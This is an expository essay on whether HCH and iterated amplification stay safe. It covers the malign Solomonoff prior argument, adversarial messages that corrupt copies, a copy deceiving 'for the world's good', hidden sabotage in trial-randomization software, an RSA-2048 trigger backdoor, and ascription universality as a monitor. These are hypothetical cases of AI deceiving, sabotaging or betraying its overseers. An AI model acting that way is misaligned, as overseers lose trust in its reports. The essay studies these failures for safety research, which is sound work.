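Philosophers have raised similar problems for theories that define a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts and objects, in Murphy's (1999) summary, that the hypothetical self's wishes would have no authority over the actual person. Sobel (1994) argued that nobody could be fully informed in the required sense, because our limitations shape how we value things. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience one the way a person who has never kissed anyone would.

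David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our desires make things good should consult idealized desires instead of actual ones. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and we would have no reason to improve the watch. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information matters because a desire based on a false picture of something isn't a desire for the thing itself. Someone comparing ice creams can clean their palate between tastings without assuming that a particular flavor ought to win. Enoch disputes this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

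A developer who uses HCH to find out what people value, rather than to define it, can accept Enoch's point but then needs an independent way to check the result. Sobel's reply is also hard to apply to HCH, because it requires knowing what each option would be like to live through, and the copies can send each other only descriptions.

Carlsmith worries that the outcome of deliberation depends on the path it takes. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist it converts would have called the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it insight afterward. Reading the same books in a different order might also lead to different values. Adding more thinkers doesn't settle which process should count. He sees no reason to stop at ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years when the procedure could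 use a hundred copies and a billion years.

He considers two replies. The first is that most reasonable routes of deliberation may lead to roughly the same conclusions. The second is that even if they don't, a person's possible future selves may still agree on enough to deserve some trust, since hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium. Developers could test the first reply on a small scale by giving HCH the same question in several framings and comparing the answers. Different answers would show that the route matters, but matching answers could mean either that the copies found a good answer or that they all ended up in the same attractor.

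## How malign reasoning could arise inside the procedure

The attractors Steiner describes make answers worse without anyone intending it. Reasoning is malign if it serves a goal that H, or the people relying on H, would reject. It is more dangerous than ordinary error because it can be adapted to avoid the checks. Other copies will notice some of the mistakes a careless copy makes, but a copy that wanted a bad drug trial to go ahead would put the false statement where nobody would look.

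A tree of well-meaning people could produce malign reasoning by carrying out a computation that none of them understands, or by passing a harmful goal from one copy of H to another. H could also decide to deceive the person asking, or someone outside the tree could interfere.

### A computation that nobody understands

In his 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, Yudkowsky argues that a tree made only of decent people need not itself be decent. He uses the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the notes he passes out of the room are in fluent Chinese. If one of the notes is an order for dinner, it doesn't reflect his taste, because he doesn't know that it is about food.

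Yudkowsky thinks a tree could lose its members' good intentions in the same way. His test case is Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. If each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic and can get no further than algebra by evening, no copy will ever understand the method. Yudkowsky doubts that a metaphor could explain it well enough for a copy to design something with it. As far as he can see, the tree could invent the method only if the copies carried out, step by step, an AI program they don't understand. That program might have goals of its own. Letting the copies break the rules when their conscience objects wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the program was doing good or harm.

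Hubinger's proofs about the power of HCH use this kind of rote work. A copy of H can correctly report which symbol is under a Turing machine's head at a given step without knowing whether the machine is checking a proof or planning a fraud. H's good character therefore has almost no influence on what the tree does in these proofs, even though they show the tree at its most capable.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful computation. But he said his case rested on the view that a system becomes misaligned only if some specific optimization process pushes it that way, not on the assumption that good parts make a good whole. A thousand copies multiplying large numbers by rote are harmless because multiplication has no goal. His plan is to start with people who aren't running any harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability but no harmful optimization,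 and repeat.

The weak step in Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that the tree must use methods its members don't understand. Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can divide up hard thinking, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Ought's trees were much too small to settle the disagreement.

Yudkowsky also considered copies who know what program they are running but can't control what it produces. The program might generate many plans and keep varying the ones the copies approve of most. After enough rounds, he expects the surviving plans to exploit weaknesses in the copies judging them. Christiano agreed that amplification fails if the copies run this kind of optimization.

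### The malign prior argument

The most detailed example of such a search going wrong concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction. Suppose a copy of H wants to forecast dropouts and decides to test every possible computer program against past data. The Solomonoff prior gives each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. To make a prediction, the forecaster discards every program that got the past data wrong and takes a weighted vote among the rest. A program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, however long either takes to run. No computer could do the full calculation, but a large enough tree could attempt a rough version.

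Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out an argument, originally Christiano's, that agents inside some of these programs could take control of the vote:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rule, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and a cell whose state counts as the program's output.
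2. Intelligent agents in such a universe could work out that its laws are simple. They could then infer that people elsewhere who use the Solomonoff prior are giving weight to the output of that cell.
3. If they want to influence other universes, they can simulate ours and set the cell to make correct predictions. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they switch to whatever output leads to the decision they prefer.
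4. An honest program has to specify our universe and the place in it where the data come from, which also takes many bits. The agents' program only needs to be about as short as the best honest one.

A program's length depends on the programming language it is written in, so the prior has many versions. The agents can ignore worlds that use a version in which their own universe takes many bits to describe. Xu guesses that this lets them concentrate their efforts by a factor of a million to a billion, which is equivalent to 20 to 30 bits of program length. If they also care mainly about important decisions, they gain another factor of perhaps 1,000, or about 10 bits.

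Xu argues that a program that outputs honest predictions and then false ones need not be longer than one that outputs only honest predictions, because the lie doesn't have to be written into the program. The agents inside it choose to lie for their own reasons, just as elections would occur in a simulation of Earth without separate instructions for each one.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly withdraws an earlier rejection of this argument. The Solomonoff prior doesn't favor data from a computer on an inhabited planet over data from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to pick out someone making a decision. A program that simulates agents who care only about decision makers doesn't need most of those bits. The comparison then depends on whether the laws of the agents' universe take more bits to describe than the honest program uses to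 pick us out, and the answer isn't obvious.

The agents still face many obstacles. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. They must care about other universes and have vast computing power to spare. They may also need to coordinate with rivals in other universes who want different decisions. Whenever an important moment passes without interference, the hypothesis that someone would interfere at that moment loses its weight. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so the moments that are easy to specify run out, though the threat may take many years to fade. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

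Another critic argued that agents inside a computer program can't simulate anyone who uses the full Solomonoff prior, since no program can compute it. They could only simulate people who use a practical approximation, which would favor fast programs and so penalize simulating one universe inside another, which is extremely slow. A commenter replied that agents can influence a calculation without running all of it, just as an expert on a panel of ten can work out how to sway a government without simulating the government or the other nine experts.

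Limiting the forecaster to programs that finish within a fixed time would help. If one of these is a good predictor 1,000 bits long, the total error of the weighted vote is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the forecasting goes on. But a forecast that gives the true outcome only a 1 in 1,000 chance adds only about 10 bits of error, so this bound still allows about 100 seriously deceptive forecasts.

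The argument's practical lesson for HCH is that a program's good record doesn't show why it predicts well. If the copies search widely enough and trust whatever fits past data, they may end up trusting a program with goals of its own. The argument doesn't show that agents in another universe would take control of an ordinary tree of statisticians.

### Goals that spread from copy to copy

A copy could also turn against the tree because of something it reads. An adversarial question is one that changes its reader's goals so much that the reader stops answering in good faith. The philosophy PhD student who studied HCH thought that a carefully chosen H could resist most ideological arguments, but was more worried about threats. For example, H might run a theorem-proving program that returns a proof that someone will simulate many copies of H and torture them forever unless H gives a certain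 answer. If H couldn't find a mistake in the proof, H might give in. Nobody has encountered a convincing argument of this kind, but a much larger search might still find one.

Steiner replied that such inputs are unlikely to turn up unless a powerful adversary looks for them, and the student agreed. The danger therefore depends partly on whether the tree could produce an adversary of its own, a problem Christiano took up in 2019. In a large enough tree, ideas compete for readers, and those most likely to be passed on become common. According to one summary of his concern, selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced us. Creatures evolved the ability to plan without anyone intending it, because planning helped them survive. Selection among ideas might similarly favor ones that lead their readers to plan how to spread them.

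Suppose everyone in the ten-level tree passes up the most convincing of the ten answers they receive. The answer that reaches the top is then the most convincing of the billion produced at the bottom level. If one in ten million of those is brilliantly manipulative, there are about 100 such answers, and the most convincing of them will reach the top unless the copies find a true answer even more convincing.

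HCH is meant to work by deliberation instead of trial and error, and Christiano thinks a strong enough deliberator may be able to suppress the competition among ideas. Trial and error is vulnerable to agents with hidden goals, which can build up a good record and then do harm a limited number of times before their mistakes count against them. Copies who accept whatever they find convincing are using a form of trial and error again.

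Demski replied that in the setting of logical induction, one can prove a version of the claim that a strong enough deliberator can suppress this competition. There is no similar theorem for HCH.

The tree may also give harmful patterns too few chances to develop. Natural selection took billions of years, whereas the ten-level tree has only nine steps. Each copy also starts with the same memories, so a pattern can survive only in the messages. A much deeper tree would give selection more steps to act, but the student reports that Christiano expects deliberate safeguards to keep ahead of these pressures as the tree grows, because effort aimed at a goal uses computing power more efficiently than accident does. This argument is more reassuring about patterns that arise by chance than about a pattern that has already led a copy to plan, because that copy's efforts are also aimed at a goal.

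### When H has a reason to deceive

A perfect copy of H will mislead people whenever H would. Joe Collman, commenting on the student's paper, gave a deliberately contrived example. H is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. A decent H would answer "42", so a faithful HCH would too.

Collman concludes that HCH responds to text with whatever text the human H thinks best, which is usually an answer but need not be. If someone asks a minor question when H knows something 1,000 times as useful, H might ignore the question and send the more useful information. H might even manipulate the reader if a disaster were close and honest persuasion would take too long.

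The student argued that if H wouldn't deliberately mislead us, neither would HCH. Collman compared this to saying that if someone wouldn't do something now, they wouldn't do it if they had a trillion dollars. New resources can change which actions best serve a person's values, even if the values stay the same. A statistician who had never slanted a review might do so after a billion copies of the statistician had found that an honest review would block a drug that could save a million lives.

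The student replied that the first system doesn't have to act on its own best judgment. A meek research assistant that worked on any question it was given, even a badly chosen one, could help people design something better. Collman agreed that such an assistant would be fine, but hadn't seen an argument that the method would produce one. HCH was supposed to be trustworthy because it imitates H. If developers want it to stick to the task where H wouldn't, they need a different reason to trust it. Blocking irrelevant answers doesn't change what H wants. If H can't write "42", H will look for a permitted answer that conveys the same message.

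How much this matters depends on how often H would be confident enough to deceive anyone. When reviewing drug trials, H probably almost never would be, especially if the developers choose someone who takes promises seriously. Collman worries that this could change quickly. If the developers asked for the last piece of information they needed to build a far more powerful AI, the answer could affect everyone's future. H might go from obviously having no reason to deviate to obviously having one, just as the system became useful.

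Malign reasoning is also harder to detect if a well-meaning H might deceive people for their own good, because a deceptive answer then doesn't prove that something has gone wrong inside the tree.

### Influence from outside

Any practical version of HCH replaces the copies with predictions, and a predictor may account for the world around H as well as H's character. Kosoy considers an AI that predicts what researchers would write after working on a problem for decades. By then, a hostile AI may have taken over and started writing in their place. An accurate predictor would factor in this possibility, so an AI that doesn't yet exist could influence the answer people receive today.

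Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a takeover is 5% a year. A prediction of 30 years of work then has a 79% chance of including a takeover. HCH avoids looking so far ahead. Kosoy compares this kind of recursion to "groundhog day", in which a researcher wakes up again and again on the same date, with a written record of all their earlier work but no memory of it. If the risk today is only 0.1% a year, 30 years' worth of repeated days has about a 3% chance of including a takeover.

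However, the risk grows with the amount of work. The ten-level tree contains 1.1 billion copies who each work for a day. At 0.1% a year, a predictor that sampled each of those days separately would place about 3,000 copies in a world where a takeover was happening. Developers are also likely to use HCH when powerful AI is close, and the risk could be much higher then. If the risk had already reached 5% a year, repeating the same day would be no safer than predicting 30 years ahead. But the researchers can use what they learn from earlier repetitions to improve their defenses, so the early repetitions carry more of the risk.

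All this assumes that the predictor models the world beyond H's office. A predictor that had learned only to continue H's notes might never represent a takeover. Developers could also take the most likely answer instead of sampling, which would usually leave out unlikely worlds. But a more capable predictor is more likely to reason about why a text exists and who wrote it, and taking the most likely answer stops helping once a takeover is the most likely explanation.

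Dai raised a more direct kind of interference, in which an AI outside the tree searches for a message that looks harmless but leads some copy of H deep inside to write an adversarial question. Even if H avoids every dangerous search, H could still read the results of someone else's search. Someone might hide such a message in the appendix of a trial protocol, for example. The student had been imagining a time when nobody with such an AI could reach HCH. This might be realistic if HCH works only on its developers' own research, but a system that reviews drug trials has to read documents written by strangers.

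### Short messages and what they cost

One defense is to limit what each copy can read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. An overseer is the person who supervises the model by answering questions with its help. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and passes other material on without looking at it.

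Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders estimated that these sizes correspond to about 10 words of typical English (the length of "Are doctors able to guess which patients got the placebo?") and about 38 words. A limit on input size has to cover the question and all the replies together, because a persuasive case can be split across several messages. Collman pointed out that the first short message only has to lead its reader to ask a question that continues the persuasion.

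A small set of inputs is also easier to check. At one minute per input, 100 people working full time could go through all 10⁸ in about eight years. Their answers would form a lookup table that could replace H. Saunders therefore suggests asking whether copies of a lookup table could do a task together. If they couldn't, neither could low-bandwidth overseers.

People who see only small pieces of a task can't use much of what they know but can't explain. A translator works less well from fragments of a text, and a statistician who sees 10 words at a time can't sense that something is wrong with a set of results. Such judgments, like the movie reviews in Ought's experiments, depend on evidence scattered over many pages. Saunders says that the AI would then no longer be learning to reason from humans. People would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for the AI to learn.

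Christiano thought explicit methods could recover a surprising amount. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters tell a judge what is in a picture. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this by claiming that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle. If the debaters still disagree at the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested to him that amplification could classify images in the same way.

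Philosophical questions may be harder to divide. Saunders points out that some divisions are dangerous even if every piece is small. If H splits "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action best serves those values?", the result is an action optimized for an approximate description of the user's values. Any mistake in the description carries over into the action, and nobody in the tree has reason to check with the user. Whoever writes H's methods would have to rule out such divisions in advance, which would require a clearer idea of corrigibility than anyone had.

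Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach, although he hoped further work would make it clearer. Short messages also make Yudkowsky's problem worse, because a copy that reads only 10 words is harder to corrupt but knows much less about what it is helping to do. Saunders thought high-bandwidth overseers might still be useful as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time.

### Rules for H, and questions to a real person

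The student proposed giving H a rulebook that forbids dangerous methods. H would never run an open-ended search over possible computations, and would reply "unable to safely answer this question" to anything that seemed to lead towards threats or manipulation. The student reasoned that people have written relatively few texts that turn readers against their former goals, so a tree that sticks to human ways of thinking is unlikely to find many more, while there is no similar record for searches through arbitrary programs.

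It is hard to say which searches such a rule should ban. Fitting a statistical model to data involves searching through possible explanations and keeping the one that fits best. Banning all such searches would rule out much of modern statistics, but to ban only the dangerous ones, H would have to recognize them beforehand. The student accepted that the rules would make HCH slower and less capable, and that developers using less cautious methods might get ahead.

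A model trained on H's answers may also draw the wrong conclusion about the rules. Collman noted that the training examples might contain no case where H had a very strong reason to break one. A model that always obeys the rules and a model that would break them in an emergency would then fit the examples equally well. The student agreed that the model would have difficulty making the right inference.

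Kosoy's proposal to ask a real person, H, whenever plausible predictions disagree may take little of H's time. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 hypotheses about H, one of which is always right. Each hypothesis predicts a definite answer to every question. Every question to H then eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so the AI will ask at most 999 questions however long it runs.

Asking H is a good defense against programs like those in Xu's argument. To do harm, such a program has to predict something that H wouldn't write. The correct hypothesis will give a different prediction, so the AI will ask H and discard the program. But this works only if the AI considers the correct hypothesis, and real models would need vastly more than 1,000 hypotheses. Kosoy has shown how to do this in a theoretical model that isn't feasible to implement.

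Even a perfect version would guarantee only that each predicted copy writes what the real H would write. If H would pass on a manipulative argument or answer "42" to a question about France, the hypotheses will agree, so the AI won't ask.

### Ascription universality

Christiano hoped to detect hidden goals with an overseer that knows everything the malign reasoning knows. In his notation, C is any computation that might cause trouble, such as a trained model or some process inside the tree, and A[C] is a question-answering system, such as HCH, that can also examine C. We can find out what A[C] believes by asking it, but C might lie, so we consider every reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs from its code, memory and behavior. An inference is unreasonable if the method works out the answer itself instead of finding it in C. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't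 know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

Let E¹[X] be A[C]'s best estimate of some quantity X, and let E² be a set of beliefs that we attribute to C. We write E for our own expectations. A[C]'s beliefs dominate C's if

E[X | Φ] = E[E¹[X] | Φ]

for every quantity X that stays within fixed limits and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. For example, let X be the number of patients out of 100 who will drop out of a trial. If we learn that A[C] expects 20 and C expects 35, we also expect 20. Knowing C's opinion gives us no reason to depart from A[C]'s.

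A[C] is ascription universal if, for every C in question, its beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that we could reasonably attribute to C. A[C] may be somewhat more powerful than C, since no fixed system could know more than every possible computation. It also doesn't have to anticipate C's lucky guesses, such as a silly assumption that happens to be true, because we would have had no reason to believe them.

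Suppose developers train a model, C, to write the software that assigns patients in a clinical trial to the drug or the placebo. C can write a plain program, whose true value is 80 points out of 100, or a faster one whose true value is only 10 because it secretly lets the drug's maker see the next assignment. An ordinary overseer notices the speed but misses the secret feature and gives the second program 90 points, so training rewards C for the sabotage.

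A universal overseer would recognize that the second program leaks the assignments. If C included the feature because the drug's maker could use it to put healthier patients in the drug group, that reason would be in C's own working. One copy of H could ask what each part of the program is for, and another could ask who would benefit from keeping a particular part. The overseer would give the program 10 points, so training would favor the plain one. If neither C nor the overseer knew of a bug, the software could still fail, but C wouldn't have been exploiting the bug.

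The same reasoning applies to the malign prior. If a program predicts well only because it is waiting for a chance to deceive us, a universal overseer would know this too and could discard the program.

Christiano also wanted HCH to check itself for malign reasoning. In his 2019 proposal, the check works roughly like this:

1. HCH answers a question and keeps a transcript of every question and answer in the tree.
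2. A filtered version of HCH looks for the best argument that something in the transcript is a problem.
3. It then judges whether that argument is good enough to reject the transcript, and the whole check runs three times.
4. If the majority verdict is to reject, HCH returns a special symbol in place of the answer.

The filtered version checks its own work in the same way. It also treats the transcript as possibly hostile, whereas the copies who wrote it trusted each other's answers. Suppose malign reasoning arises once in a million runs, and a check is 10 times as likely to go wrong because it needs a larger computation. Each check then fails once in 100,000 runs. If failures are independent, two or more of the three checks fail only about three times in 10 billion. But if a particular text corrupts every copy that reads it, all three checks may fail together.

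One commenter asked how such a filter was better than telling people to be careful. It would be better if it had all the information available to the malign reasoning, but nobody has shown that it would. Christiano thinks the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is ascription universal. He had informal reasons to expect that it could be, but no proof, and he called his definition preliminary.

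Whether A[C] dominates C depends on who is judging. To dominate C from our point of view, A[C] has to know everything relevant that we know. A debate judged by Christiano might be universal from his point of view but not from that of someone with different knowledge. Short messages make dominance harder to achieve because they cut H off from knowledge that we still have. Christiano considered judging the system from a less informed point of view, such as that of someone who knows little chemistry. He thought it should be fairly reassuring if such a person would expect good results, but admitted that it is hard to say when a limited point of view is good enough.

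Universality also assumes that A[C]'s answers reveal what it believes. If H might answer "42" for the good of the world, we can't assume they do. The definition doesn't guarantee that the answers are true either. It requires only that we trust them, and we might trust them because A[C] has found convincing but invalid arguments.

Some harmful behavior may not correspond to anything the finished model believes. Hubinger pointed out that a search for ways to betray people could happen during training and leave only its results in the model, like entries in a lookup table. An overseer that examined only the finished model might find no plan, so the overseer would need to be universal with respect to the whole training process.

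The overseer also has to anticipate situations that haven't arisen. A model might behave well until it learns that someone has factored RSA-2048, and only then act against its users. It doesn't yet know that it will do this, so an overseer that knows everything the model knows may not find out either. Christiano proposes having an AI adversary search for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably. The adversary could describe a situation like the RSA-2048 one without producing the factors, and developers would then train the model to behave well in it. Nobody has shown that the adversary would find every dangerous situation, or that a useful model could behave acceptably in every situation the adversary might describe.
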